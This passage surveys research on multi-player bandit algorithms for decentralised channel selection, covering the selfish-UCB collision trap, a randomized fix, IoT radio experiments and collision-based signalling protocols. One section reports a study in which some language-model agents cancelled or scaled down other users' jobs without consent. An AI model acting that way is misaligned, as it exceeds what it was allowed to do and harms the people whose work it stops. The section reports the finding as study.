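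This penalty tends to push agents onto different channels. Suppose two agents both prefer a channel with mean 0.9 to one with mean 0.8. As they collide, their averages for the better channel fall, and the agent with the weaker record there leaves first. The other agent's average then recovers because it has the channel to itself. Whenever the agent that left tries the better channel again, it collides and receives nothing. If it has never had a success there, the uncertainty bonus alone must exceed 0.8 to bring it back. This happens only about 7 times in the first 10,000 rounds and 11 times in the first million. Each visit reduces the two agents' combined expected reward by 1.7, but visits become so rare that the total loss grows only logarithmically.

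This explains why selfish agents often spread out but does not prove that they always do. Besson and Kaufmann recommend the algorithm, which they call Selfish, mainly because it worked well in simulations.

### Where the reward goes

To locate the losses, Besson and Kaufmann write system regret as a sum of three terms. Call the N best channels good and the rest bad, and let m be the mean of the worst good channel. Each time an agent picks a channel counts as one use, so two agents on the same channel make two uses in one round. Over T rounds,

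system regret = Σ over bad channels (m − μₖ) × (uses of k)
+ Σ over good channels (μₖ − m) × (T − uses of k)
+ Σ over all channels μₖ × (uses of k that collided)

where all uses are expected numbers. The table applies the formula to single rounds with two agents and three channels with means 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The best welfare is 1.4, and m is 0.5.

| Channels chosen | Bad channels used | Good channels idle | Collisions | Total loss |
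|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Both 0.9 | 0 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The middle term can be negative because two agents on the best channel can together use it more times than there are rounds. This corrects the collision term, which counts the channel's full value as lost for each colliding agent, although only one of them could have received it.

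Besson and Kaufmann prove that the total regret is never smaller than the first term. When there are as many agents as channels, no channel is bad, so the first term is zero and all the regret comes from collisions between agents.

### Six agents on nine channels

In their simulations, Besson and Kaufmann used a refined index called kl-UCB, which did better than the square-root bonus. For a channel with average p after n tries, the index in round t is the highest mean q that satisfies

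n × kl(p, q) ≤ log t, where kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The quantity kl(p, q) measures how badly an average of p fits a channel with mean q. After ten failures in ten tries, the kl-based index at round 1,000 is 0.50, compared with 0.59 for ordinary UCB. Agents therefore waste fewer tries on channels that almost always fail.

The main test had six agents on the nine channels described above, with 1,000 runs. Each run lasted 5,000 rounds according to the plot captions and 10,000 according to the text. The established algorithm in the comparison was RhoRand, which Anandkumar and others published in 2011. A RhoRand agent draws a random rank between 1 and N and tries the channel with that rank in its own list of indexes. After a collision, it draws a new rank. It therefore has to know N, and it needs sensing to judge a channel separately from the collisions there.

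Selfish had neither kind of information, yet its regret was clearly lower than RhoRand's. It also beat RhoRand across 500 problems in which Besson and Kaufmann drew the channel means at random. Their algorithms RandTopM and MCTopM, which use sensing and are given N, did better than Selfish with six agents, but all three performed about equally well with two agents on nine channels.

Selfish did much worse when nine agents had to share nine channels with random means. RandTopM and MCTopM soon stopped losing reward, while Selfish and RhoRand had large regret. One agent has to use the worst channel, whose mean is 0.1 on average in such problems. A rough calculation with the kl-UCB index suggests that an agent on a channel with mean 0.1 still tries each of the eight others about 80 times in 5,000 rounds. This causes about 650 collisions, and in each one the agent already on the channel also loses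 its reward. Agents on the next-worst channels cause further collisions in the same way. In a harder problem with 17 agents on 17 channels, only MCTopM avoided dramatic failure.

Results for full networks are mixed, since Selfish still beat RhoRand when nine agents used the nine evenly spaced channels. But most of Selfish's good results come from cases with more channels than agents.

### Rare runs that fail completely

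With three channels, Besson and Kaufmann found a different kind of failure, in which Selfish did well in most runs but very badly in a few. The channels had means of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and each of the 1,000 runs lasted 5,000 rounds. Selfish lost at least 5,000 units of reward in 17 runs with two agents and in 11 runs with three. Two agents can earn about 7,000 units in 5,000 rounds, so each of those 17 runs lost more than 70% of the possible reward. None of the other algorithms lost more than 100 units in any run with two agents.

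This is hard to see in the average over all runs. If each of the 17 bad runs lost between 5,000 and 7,000, together they add only 85 to 119 to the average. The average is therefore a moderate regret that hardly any single run had.

Short simulations can also make a linear loss look logarithmic. Besson and Kaufmann give the example of a rule whose regret is log T in 999 runs out of 1,000 and T in the remaining one. Its expected regret is

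0.999 log T + 0.001 T

The average regret is 7.9 after 1,000 rounds, and only 1.0 of that comes from the failing runs. After a million rounds it is about 1,014, almost all of it from the failing runs. A simulation with 1,000 runs also has a 37% chance of containing no failing run. This is why Besson and Kaufmann plot the distribution of regret over the runs as well as its average.

Selfish also performed badly in many of the 1,000 three-channel problems with randomly drawn means, with either two or three agents, so the three-channel example is not a special case.

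### How two agents get stuck together

An agent running Selfish chooses at random only when channels tie for the highest index. If two agents have the same record on every channel, they compute the same indexes, so unless there is a tie they choose the same channel and both receive nothing. Each then records one failed try on that channel, so their records are still identical in the next round.

This can start very early. Suppose there are two agents and two channels, A with mean 0.9 and B with mean 0.1. In round 1 the agents have no records, so they choose at random, and half the time they choose different channels. When they do, they swap in round 2, because each agent tries the channel it has not used yet. If A works in both rounds and B fails in both, each agent then has one success in one try on A and none in one try on B. The table shows what both agents do from then on with the ordinary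 UCB index.

| Round | Record on A | Record on B | Index of A | Index of B | Both choose | Both receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1.59 | 0.59 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1.02 | 0.74 | A | 0 |
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | B | 0 |
| 6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.85 | 0.63 | A | 0 |
| 7 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | A | 0 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | B | 0 |

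As intended, the collision penalty drives both agents away from the crowded channel. But they switch in the same round and to the same channel, so they keep colliding even though one channel is always empty.

Besson and Kaufmann discovered such traps with a program that goes through every possible course of the first few rounds. For two agents and two channels, they found that the probability of getting stuck is at least

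½ μ_A² (1 − μ_B)² + ½ μ_B² (1 − μ_A)²

The first term is the probability of the sequence just described, in which the agents start on different channels, A works twice and B fails twice. The second term is the probability of the same sequence with A and B swapped. The true probability is higher because agents can also get stuck later.

The formula gives 0.328 for means of 0.9 and 0.1. Besson and Kaufmann quote this number for their three-channel example, but the formula covers only two channels. They report that 325 of 1,000 simulated runs with the ordinary UCB index went badly. The formula gives only 0.06 for two channels with means of 0.5, and it gives zero for two perfect channels. Besson and Kaufmann note that one can prove the total regret of Selfish stays bounded in that case.

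With more channels, two agents' records have to match in more places before the agents get stuck. Besson and Kaufmann conjecture that the risk of getting stuck falls as the numbers of agents and channels grow, which fits the good results with six agents on nine channels. But the risk remains above zero, and even a small chance of losing reward in every round makes expected regret linear.

### Why chance does not separate them

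Since agents choose at random when indexes tie, a tie could free a stuck pair. Boursier and Perchet (2018) show in an appendix to *SIC-MMAB* that such a tie may never occur with the UCB index. They assume that when the two records become identical, each channel has a different number of successes, as in the example, where A has one and B has none. Collisions bring no successes, so these numbers don't change while the agents are stuck.

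Let s and s′ be the numbers of successes on two channels, n and n′ the numbers of tries, and L the logarithm of the number of rounds. A tie requires

s/n + √(2L/n) = s′/n′ + √(2L/n′)

The bonus here is twice the one used above, but the argument works for both. If n = n′, the bonuses cancel and s must equal s′, which contradicts the assumption. If n and n′ differ, one can move the averages to one side and square twice to remove the roots. The result is a quadratic equation,

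aL² + bL + c = 0

in which a, b and c are rational numbers and a is not zero. But L is the natural logarithm of a whole number greater than 1. By the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem, such a logarithm is transcendental, which means that it solves no polynomial equation with rational coefficients, apart from the trivial 0 = 0. A tie is therefore impossible, and the two agents collide in every later round.

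The probability p that a pair gets stuck early in this way does not depend on the length of the run. If a stuck pair lowers the group's welfare by an average of d per round, expected regret over T rounds is at least about p × d × T. In the two-channel example, d is 1, which is all the welfare the channels could provide.

The proof assumes a machine that can distinguish any two different numbers, however close. An ordinary computer stores about 16 significant digits, so it treats two indexes as equal if they differ only beyond that. Breaking the tie at random could then separate the agents. In their later survey, Boursier and Perchet therefore list linear regret as still unproved for real computers.

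By a rough estimate, this would help very little in practice. After two stuck agents have alternated between two channels for t rounds, the indexes differ by at most about one part in t, so the chance that rounding makes them equal in a given round is on the order of t × 10⁻¹⁶. Summing these chances over the rounds shows that a tie becomes likely only after about a hundred million rounds. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, it practically never happens. Even a tie would not separate the agents if their software always picked the first tied channel on the list.

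The trap depends on conditions that are easy to break. The agents must run the same rule and reach the same records at the same time, and the rewards must be coarse enough for exact matches to occur. If each successful message also came with a finely measured signal strength, two agents would almost never have the same average. The proof covers only the UCB index, and the evidence of permanent collisions under kl-UCB comes from simulations.

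### A little noise in the index

Besson and Kaufmann considered letting agents take a random action after, say, ten collisions in a row. They did not pursue the idea because such a rule is hard to analyse and tune. Without sensing, an agent would also have to infer collisions from zero rewards, which are common on a poor channel even without collisions.

Trinh and Combes (2021), in *A High Performance, Low Complexity Algorithm for Multi-Player Bandits*, found a simpler remedy, which they call Randomized Selfish KL-UCB. In each round, an agent adds a small random number to the index of each channel and picks the channel with the highest sum:

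kl-UCB index + Z / t

Here Z is a fresh draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each agent draws its own Z for each channel. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 in round 100 and 0.0001 in round 10,000.

Such tiny noise can separate stuck agents because the highest channel indexes get close to each other. Every collision lowers the index of the channel the agents are on, until another channel overtakes it. After many rounds, the highest indexes differ by less than the noise, which shrinks only as 1/t. Eventually the noise leads one agent to choose channel A and the other channel B. Each agent is then alone for a round, and if one succeeds and the other doesn't, their records will differ.

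The noise must also be small enough not to disturb agents that have found good channels. If two channels have indexes 0.1 apart, the noise in round 100 would have to be about seven standard deviations from its mean to reverse their order. For any fixed gap, the chance of a reversal falls so fast that the expected number of reversals over an unlimited run is finite. Trinh and Combes use this to prove that a single agent does as well in the long run as with plain kl-UCB, which is asymptotically optimal. The result also applies to one learner among agents that never change channels, since the learner then faces a single-agent problem in which the occupied channels give zero reward.

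The first test of the remedy used two agents on two channels with means of 0.9 and 0.1, the setting where the trap is most dangerous. Plain Selfish with kl-UCB had linear regret in almost 200 of 500 runs, each lasting 10,000 rounds. With the added noise, regret stayed below 1,000 in every run, compared with the roughly 10,000 in total reward that the agents could have earned.

The failure rate of almost 40% for plain Selfish also helps explain a result that Besson and Kaufmann left unexplained. Their program computed the same minimum risk for kl-UCB as for UCB, yet kl-UCB failed in only 17 of 1,000 runs with two agents on three channels. The extra channel probably explains much of this low rate, since kl-UCB fails often with only two channels.

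### Comparison with agents that signal by colliding

Trinh and Combes then compared their rule with algorithms that have proven guarantees under the same feedback. Two of these, SIC-MMAB2 and EC-SIC, coordinate the agents using deliberate collisions as signals. Trinh and Combes supplied them with facts about the channels that agents would not normally know, such as the mean of the worst channel. The tests covered 2 to 10 agents on 3 to 15 channels and lasted two million rounds.

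Randomized Selfish had much lower regret in almost all of them. With five agents on ten poor channels, whose means were between 0.1 and 0.2, its regret was 200 times smaller than EC-SIC's. Signalling is slow on such channels because a receiver that gets nothing cannot immediately tell whether it has collided or found the channel busy. *SIC-MMAB* estimates that sending one bit reliably takes about log T divided by the lowest mean, which is 145 rounds here.

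The length of the test also favoured the selfish rule. The test ran for two million rounds, but with two agents and three channels whose means ranged from 0.01 to 0.99, the first exploration phase of SIC-MMAB2 alone would have taken more than 20 million. The comparison therefore shows which algorithm does better in the first two million rounds, while the guarantee for SIC-MMAB2 concerns much longer runs.

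Randomized Selfish did worse than SIC-MMAB2 when all channels had the same mean. In that case the agents have nothing to learn about the channels and only need to avoid collisions, which SIC-MMAB2 arranges at the start. When Trinh and Combes drew the means at random between 0.49 and 0.51, SIC-MMAB2's advantage disappeared.

They also compared the rule with algorithms that observe collisions or the state of the channel. The rule often did much better than SIC-MMAB, the version of the signalling algorithm that observes collisions. It came close to MCTopM and sometimes outperformed it.

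A further test had agents arrive and leave at random, which disrupts algorithms that rely on a common schedule. There were ten channels, and agents stayed for 500 to 10,000 rounds on average. Randomized Selfish earned 91% to 97% of what a controller with full knowledge of the channels would have earned. The baseline, Musical Chairs, in which an agent tries random channels until a message gets through and then stays put, earned 69% to 90%. It reached 90% in the busiest network, where Randomized Selfish reached 93%. About eight of the ten channels were in use there, and agents gain little from learning which channels are best when they occupy nearly all of them anyway.

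### The missing proof

Trinh and Combes conjecture that Randomized Selfish has logarithmic regret, but could not prove it for more than one agent. The noise removes the only well-understood failure, but a proof would also have to show that agents with different records cannot keep colliding for long. The usual analysis of UCB does not help because each agent's rewards depend on what the others are learning.

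The simulations cannot settle the question either. If one run in 1,000 failed, a test with 500 runs would have a 61% chance of showing no failure. Many of the other comparisons averaged as few as 50 runs. The results make frequent failures unlikely in the cases tested, but confirming a conjecture about unlimited time also requires ruling out very rare ones.

No proof or refutation appears to have been published since. Besson and Kaufmann had left open whether logarithmic regret is possible without sensing. Lugosi and Mehrabian showed in 2018 that it is, for agents with some advance information. A few weeks after Trinh and Combes proposed the noisy rule, they and Huang removed the need for that information with a different approach. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (Huang, Combes and Trinh, 2021) proves logarithmic regret for agents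 that know only the number of channels and the length of the run. These agents first agree on one good channel, then use collisions on it to exchange information.

All these agents follow a common protocol, so the results don't show that selfish agents can do the same. Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm only against SIC-MMAB2 and EC-SIC, so their tests don't show whether it beats Randomized Selfish in practice. Gan's *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* (October 2026) lists the algorithms with proven guarantees for agents that see only their own rewards. The list includes Huang and colleagues' algorithm but not Randomized Selfish, and Gan describes Besson and Kaufmann's work on this kind of feedback as empirical.

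## Tests with radio devices and with language-model agents

In the collision model, every agent transmits in every round, but most small networked devices in the Internet of Things (IoT), such as meters and environmental sensors, are silent nearly all the time. Many use unlicensed radio bands, which anyone may use within limits on power and airtime. To save battery power, such a device sends a short message without first checking whether the channel is free, then waits for an acknowledgement from the base station. This is no-sensing feedback, because a missing acknowledgement does not reveal what went wrong.

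### Two thousand devices that rarely transmit

In *Multi-Armed Bandit Learning in IoT Networks*, Bonnefoi, Besson and colleagues (2018) simulated 2,000 such devices on ten channels. In each one-second slot, every device had a 1 in 1,000 chance of transmitting, and colliding messages were lost. Some devices never changed channel, and 30% of these were on the busiest channel and 1% on the quietest. Each of the others ran its own bandit algorithm to choose a channel for each message. The simulation covered a million slots, or about 12 days, and each device sent about 1,000 messages.

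When 10% of the devices could choose their channel, they delivered 83% of their messages by choosing at random, 88% with UCB and 89% with Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible success rate for each channel from past results and picks the channel with the highest. EXP3, a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits, did worse than UCB and Thompson sampling despite its broader guarantee.

We can calculate from the paper's formulas how well perfectly informed selfish devices would do. They would fill the quietest channels until none could gain by moving. For the devices that choose their channel, the table gives the share of messages that get through.

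| Share of devices that choose | Random choice | Selfish equilibrium | Best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.9% | 96.2% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 82.7% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 83.4% |
| 100% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% |

The equilibrium wastes at most half a percentage point. When 10% of devices choose their channels, UCB loses nearly two more points to learning, presumably because the devices still try busy channels now and then.

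When all devices can choose their channels, there is nothing to gain from learning, because a channel carries the same average traffic whether 200 devices always use it or 2,000 devices each use it for a tenth of their messages. Bonnefoi and colleagues were surprised that UCB and Thompson sampling remained close to the optimum, since the rewards are far from i.i.d., but random choice is just as close. The result shows that learning did no harm, but leaves open whether the devices could have coordinated if coordination had mattered.

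Two selfish agents cannot get stuck colliding forever here either. Two devices with identical records collide only if they transmit in the same slot, which happens about once in a million slots.

Resending lost messages brings back some of the danger. *Upper-Confidence Bound for Channel Selection in LPWA Networks with Retransmissions* (Bonnefoi, Besson and colleagues, 2019) considers devices that wait a random time of up to ten slots after a collision and then try again. Two devices that collide and stay on the same channel have a one in ten chance of picking the same slot again. In simulations with up to 400 devices on one channel, a second attempt was up to ten percentage points more likely to collide than a first. UCB makes this worse by concentrating a device's messages on one channel. But in the paper's tests, plain UCB did just as well as rules that choose a channel separately for each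 retransmission.

### Eleven days in Rennes

Moy and Besson (2019), in *Decentralized Spectrum Learning for IoT Wireless Networks Collision Mitigation*, installed UCB on a device in a working network in Rennes, France. The network used LoRaWAN, a standard for long-range, low-power radio, on three channels near 868 MHz where a device may transmit at most 1% of the time. The device sent 129 messages over 11 days, one every two hours. A message counted as a success only if its acknowledgement came back on the same channel.

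| Channel | Messages | Acknowledged | Success rate | UCB index at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 868.1 MHz | 29 | 0 | 0% | 0.29 |
| 868.3 MHz | 61 | 7 | 11.5% | 0.31 |
| 868.5 MHz | 39 | 2 | 5.1% | 0.30 |

In this test, the device using UCB received nine acknowledgements for 129 transmissions, a success rate of 7.0%. Moy and Besson calculate that random choice would have averaged 5.5%, or about seven acknowledgements, so the gain was about two messages. They project that UCB would double the success rate in the long run, to 11.5%, when the device would use the best channel nearly all the time. People often cite this doubling as the test's result. Boursier and Perchet, for example, write that the device achieved it within 129 transmissions.

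That projection is uncertain because seven successes in 61 tries are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 22%. The test also had no second device choosing channels at random for comparison. The projection describes the long run, and the three indexes in the last column of the table, calculated with the uncertainty bonus used earlier, were still almost equal. If the measured rates are right, the device, which transmits every two hours, would need about 1,000 messages, or nearly three months, before it had sent 70% of them on the best channel. Its overall success rate would then be about 9%.

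The test shows that UCB can run on a cheap device in a real network without changing the network's protocol, and that the device moves towards channels that have worked better. In the last two days it used 868.3 MHz four times as often as 868.1 MHz. *Reinforcement Learning for Physical Layer Communications* (2021) lists four possible reasons why that channel worked better, which the test could not distinguish: collisions with other LoRaWAN devices, collisions with devices using other standards, other radio signals, and poor propagation.

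Only one device was learning, so this was close to the single-agent problem for which UCB was designed. If most devices in Rennes had been learning, they might have crowded onto the better channel and made it worse. Moy and Besson expect the benefit to shrink when a large majority of devices learn. Their earlier laboratory demonstration, MALIN, had one or two learning devices, and *GNU Radio Implementation of MALIN* (2019) mentions a test with about 100 as possible future work.

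### Several learners on real radios

*Efficient Resource Allocation Framework for LoRaWAN Network via Online Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which eight devices learned at the same time. The devices were in a laboratory, two to three metres from a base station, and each sent a message about every 30 seconds for six hours. Each device had to choose a channel, a transmission power and a spreading factor, a setting that trades speed for range.

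| Method | Messages delivered |
|---|---|
| Base station assigns channels, devices learn the rest | 80.9% |
| Devices learn all three settings separately | 80.4% |
| Random choice | 70.3% |
| Simple bandit | 70.0% |

Assigning the channels centrally made no measurable difference. With about 5,300 messages per method, chance alone would often produce a gap larger than half a percentage point. The simple bandit did badly because it had to try every combination of settings before it could start learning. In the last half hour it delivered 75% of messages, compared with 70% for random choice. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from devices avoiding one another, because they also learned better power levels and spreading factors.

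Wang and colleagues also simulated 100 devices on channels whose quality ranking reversed after 1,000 hours. The share of messages delivered by devices that learned all three settings dropped from about 89% to 76%, but recovered within 200 hours. Devices with centrally assigned channels never recovered, because the base station had assigned the channels only once. A base station that reassigned channels from time to time could avoid this problem. UCB reacts slowly to such changes, so *Schwarz Information Criterion Aided MAB for Resource Allocation in Dynamic LoRa System* (2025) adds to a variant of UCB a statistical test that restarts learning when a channel's success rate appears to have changed.

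Phones and laptops similarly choose between nearby Wi-Fi and mobile networks, whose bandwidth they share with other users. Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan (2017), in *Shrewd Selection Speeds Surfing*, modelled this as a congestion game in which every device learns. In their simulations, EXP3 often did worse than simple greedy rules. It sometimes took the equivalent of more than 14 days to settle, and the devices lost time whenever they switched networks.

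Smart EXP3, an improved version of EXP3, makes a device stay on a network for a block of time that gets longer each time it picks that network. Because devices start their blocks at different times, fewer of them switch at once. If a new network turns out to be worse, the device usually goes back after a single time slot, before others react to its move. In real-world tests, downloads were up to 18% faster than with the alternative. The study supports the idea that many learners can share networks well, but only for an algorithm adapted for the purpose.

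*Potential and Pitfalls of Multi-Armed Bandits for Decentralized Spatial Reuse in WLANs* (2018) studies neighbouring Wi-Fi networks that each learn the best settings for themselves. The networks can learn to share the radio spectrum well if they have equal opportunities. If some are in much worse locations than others, the outcome can be unfair, and competition can keep the networks from discovering the best settings.

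### One AI agent per user, or one for everyone

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied shared resources using AI agents based on large language models. These agents read instructions, use software tools and can send messages. Unlike bandit learners, they don't play the same game thousands of times to learn its rewards. The results therefore concern decentralised allocation in general and are not evidence about UCB.

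The study compares a coordinator, one agent that serves all users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. It covers 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario for each arrangement. In the four settings, researchers share a budget for using an AI model, programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups place a joint food order or travel booking. The study uses up to five models in each setting. The table gives average scores for two of them, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and its team scores are for teams whose agents could communicate.

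| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the optimum | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: value of merged code, as a share of the optimum | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

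In the shared-budget setting, teams that could not communicate scored 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Much of the loss therefore differed from the waste at a selfish equilibrium, where agents pursue their own users' interests, because an agent that never submits its user's jobs does not help that user. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs they did not finish.

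In the same setting, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or scaled down other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group could do better even though the users whose jobs were stopped did worse.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams did better than the coordinator. In the code queue, Opus 5 did not need a lead. Once every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, the team came close to the 97% it reached with a lead. The users still had separate agents, but who went first now depended on a common ranking, so this is a form of coordinated allocation.

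At the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams without messaging did at least as well as teams with it for four of the five models. Agents often had the necessary information but offered a patient a later appointment or a place on a waiting list instead of moving a routine visit. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's. However, the coordinator appears not to have had these instructions, so it might have improved too.

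In the joint orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order was almost always sent the request, but it received the message before committing to the order in only 47% to 67% of runs. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. With the check, 73% of the Opus 5 teams and 62% of the Sonnet 5 teams honoured the request, compared with 46% and 30% in reruns without it.

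## Coordination without a controller

When language-model agents shared a queue for merging code, a common priority order helped them almost as much as a lead agent did. Bandit learners can also agree on rules in advance, and good rules can replace a controller even if the agents can't exchange messages. Most research on such rules uses the collision model, with no more agents than resources and each resource having the same value for every agent.

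### What a controller would lose

A controller that assigns every agent and sees every reward never causes a collision. It still loses some reward, because it has to find out which N resources are best. Anantharam, Varaiya and Walrand worked out in 1987 how much it must lose. As before, call the N best resources good and the rest bad, and let m be the mean of the worst good resource. Over a long run of T rounds, regret is at least about

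log T × Σ over bad resources (m − μₖ) / kl(μₖ, m)

Here kl is the quantity from the kl-UCB index, which measures how badly an average fits a given mean. If kl(μₖ, m) is small, resource k is hard to tell apart from one with mean m. The controller has to try resource k about log T / kl(μₖ, m) times to be confident enough that it is worse. Each try adds m − μₖ to the regret, because an agent has to leave the worst good resource to make it. The bound covers every algorithm that does reasonably well on all problems. This excludes rules such as always using the first N resources on the list, which would have no regret if those happened to be the best.

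The table applies the formula to six agents over 10,000 rounds, using the nine channels from Besson and Kaufmann's main test, whose means run from 0.1 to 0.9. The worst of the six good channels has a mean of 0.4.

| Mean of bad channel | Loss per try | Tries | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 426 | 43 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 101 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 41 | 12 |

The controller loses about 75 units out of a possible 39,000. More than half of that loss comes from the channel with mean 0.3, which loses little reward per try but takes a long time to rule out. The formula describes very long runs, so these numbers are only rough estimates for 10,000 rounds.

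### Taking turns by agreement

Agents can avoid most collisions without signalling if they have fixed ranks from 1 to N. In Liu and Zhao's 2010 scheme, each agent learns the resources' values for itself and rotates over the N it thinks best. When agent 1 is on its best resource, agent 2 is on its second best, agent 3 is on its third best, and so on. In the next round, each agent moves down one place. Over time, all agents get the same reward.

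The scheme works only while the agents rank the resources in the same order. Suppose agent 1 ranks A above B, and agent 2 ranks B above A. When agent 1 goes to its best resource and agent 2 to its second best, both go to A. According to Boursier and Perchet, such disagreements last on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, where Δ is the gap between the means. For a gap of 0.01, that is about 10,000 rounds.

Bubeck and others found a way to avoid even these collisions. An agent's estimates of the K means form a point in a K-dimensional cube, and the agents agree beforehand on a map that gives every point an allocation. The map ensures that agents with slightly different estimates still go to different resources, although some may get a slightly worse one. With high probability, the agents never collide. But the proven bound on regret grows with the square root of T and with K^5.5, which is about 177,000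 when K is nine.

### Separating after a collision

Agents that can see collisions do not need ranks. In the simplest method, random re-drawing, an agent that collides picks a new resource at random, and an agent that doesn't collide stays where it is. Musical Chairs, the baseline in Trinh and Combes's test with arriving and departing agents, differs only in that an agent keeps its place after its first round without a collision, even if others collide with it later.

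This makes Musical Chairs much faster in a full network. Suppose ten agents share ten channels, and nine are on separate channels when the tenth collides with one of them. Under re-drawing, both colliding agents pick again, and they have a 2% chance per round of landing on different channels among the two left unoccupied. Under Musical Chairs, only the tenth agent moves, and it has a 10% chance per round of finding the free channel.

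Agents can also learn N from their collisions. If everyone chooses at random, an agent collides with probability

1 − (1 − 1/K)ᴺ⁻¹

If all agents choose among nine channels uniformly at random, each agent's chance of a collision in a given round is 44.5% with six agents and 50.7% with seven, so several hundred rounds are usually enough for an agent to tell whether there are six or seven.

Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, who introduced Musical Chairs in 2016, let all agents explore at random first and then play Musical Chairs on the N best resources. During exploration, six agents choosing at random among the nine channels have a welfare of 1.7, compared with the best possible 3.9. Each agent must try each channel on the order of log T/Δ² times, where Δ is now the gap between the worst good channel and the best bad one. For a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, exploration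 takes around 12,000 rounds and loses 28,000 units of welfare, while the controller's bound is 112. Agents must also know Δ to decide when to stop exploring. Joshi and others reduced the loss by having agents play Musical Chairs first to spread out, and then explore in rotation without colliding.

MCTopM, from Besson and Kaufmann, combines Musical Chairs with UCB. Each agent keeps a list of the N resources with the highest UCB indexes and looks for a free one among them. Once it finds one, it stays there despite collisions and moves only if that resource drops off the list. Agents observe the state of their resource separately from collisions, so collisions do not distort their averages as they do in selfish UCB.

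Besson and Kaufmann proved that the regret of MCTopM is logarithmic and that each agent tries every bad resource about as rarely as an agent learning alone can. Their bound on collisions is very loose. According to the comparison in *SIC-MMAB*, it is proportional to N³ times a sum of inverse squared gaps. For six agents on the nine channels, the coefficient of log T is about 240,000, up to a constant factor, compared with 8 for the controller. In simulations, MCTopM did much better than the bound suggests.

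### Collisions as messages

In the methods so far, agents treat a collision only as a signal to move. *SIC-MMAB* introduced an algorithm of the same name in which agents use collisions to send numbers. SIC stands for "synchronisation involves communication". If all agents start in the same round and count rounds together, they can reserve some rounds for messages.

The agents first need ranks, so that they know whose turn it is. After a period of Musical Chairs, every agent has its own channel. An agent on channel k waits there through round 2k of the ranking procedure, then moves up one channel per round. Suppose three agents are on channels 2, 5 and 7. The agent from channel 2 starts moving in round 5, meets the agent on channel 5 in round 7 and the one on channel 7 in round 9. The agent from channel 5 starts moving in round 11 and meets the one on channel 7 in round 12. Each agent has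 then collided twice, so it concludes that there are three agents. Its rank is one plus the number of collisions it had while waiting, so the agents from channels 2, 5 and 7 get ranks 1, 2 and 3. The procedure takes 2K rounds for K channels.

The agents then alternate between exploration and communication. In exploration phase p, they rotate over all undecided resources until each agent has tried each one 2ᵖ times. In the communication phase, every agent waits on a resource of its own. It sends a 1 by moving to the receiver's resource, which causes a collision, and a 0 by staying where it is.

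Suppose that after three phases the sender has tried channel C 14 times, with 11 successes. It sends 11 in four bits, starting with the least significant bit. The receiver already knows the number of tries from the schedule.

| Round | Value of the bit | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | joins the receiver | collides, adds 1 |
| 2 | 2 | joins the receiver | collides, adds 2 |
| 3 | 4 | stays away | no collision |
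| 4 | 8 | joins the receiver | collides, adds 8 |

The receiver adds 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 and divides by 14 to get the sender's estimated mean, 0.79. If rewards can take values other than 0 and 1, the sender randomly rounds its total up or down so that the rounded value equals the true total on average. For example, it sends 11.3 as 12 with probability 0.3 and as 11 otherwise.

Once all messages have arrived, every agent has the same pooled data, so they all agree on which resources to keep and which to drop. Their ranks determine who gets which good resource. An agent that has been assigned a resource stays on it for the rest of the run.

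A message about 2ᵖ tries needs only about p bits, so communication takes up a negligible share of a long run, but early on it can take much longer than exploration. With six agents and nine channels, each agent sends nine numbers to each of the five others, which makes 270 messages. Sending them after the third exploration phase takes 1,080 rounds, while the phase itself lasts 72. *SIC-MMAB* acknowledges that the total reward lost to communication is proportional to KN³ and can exceed all other losses in a large network. Later versions reduce this loss by having a leader collect the data and send back the decisions.

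### One agent explores for everyone

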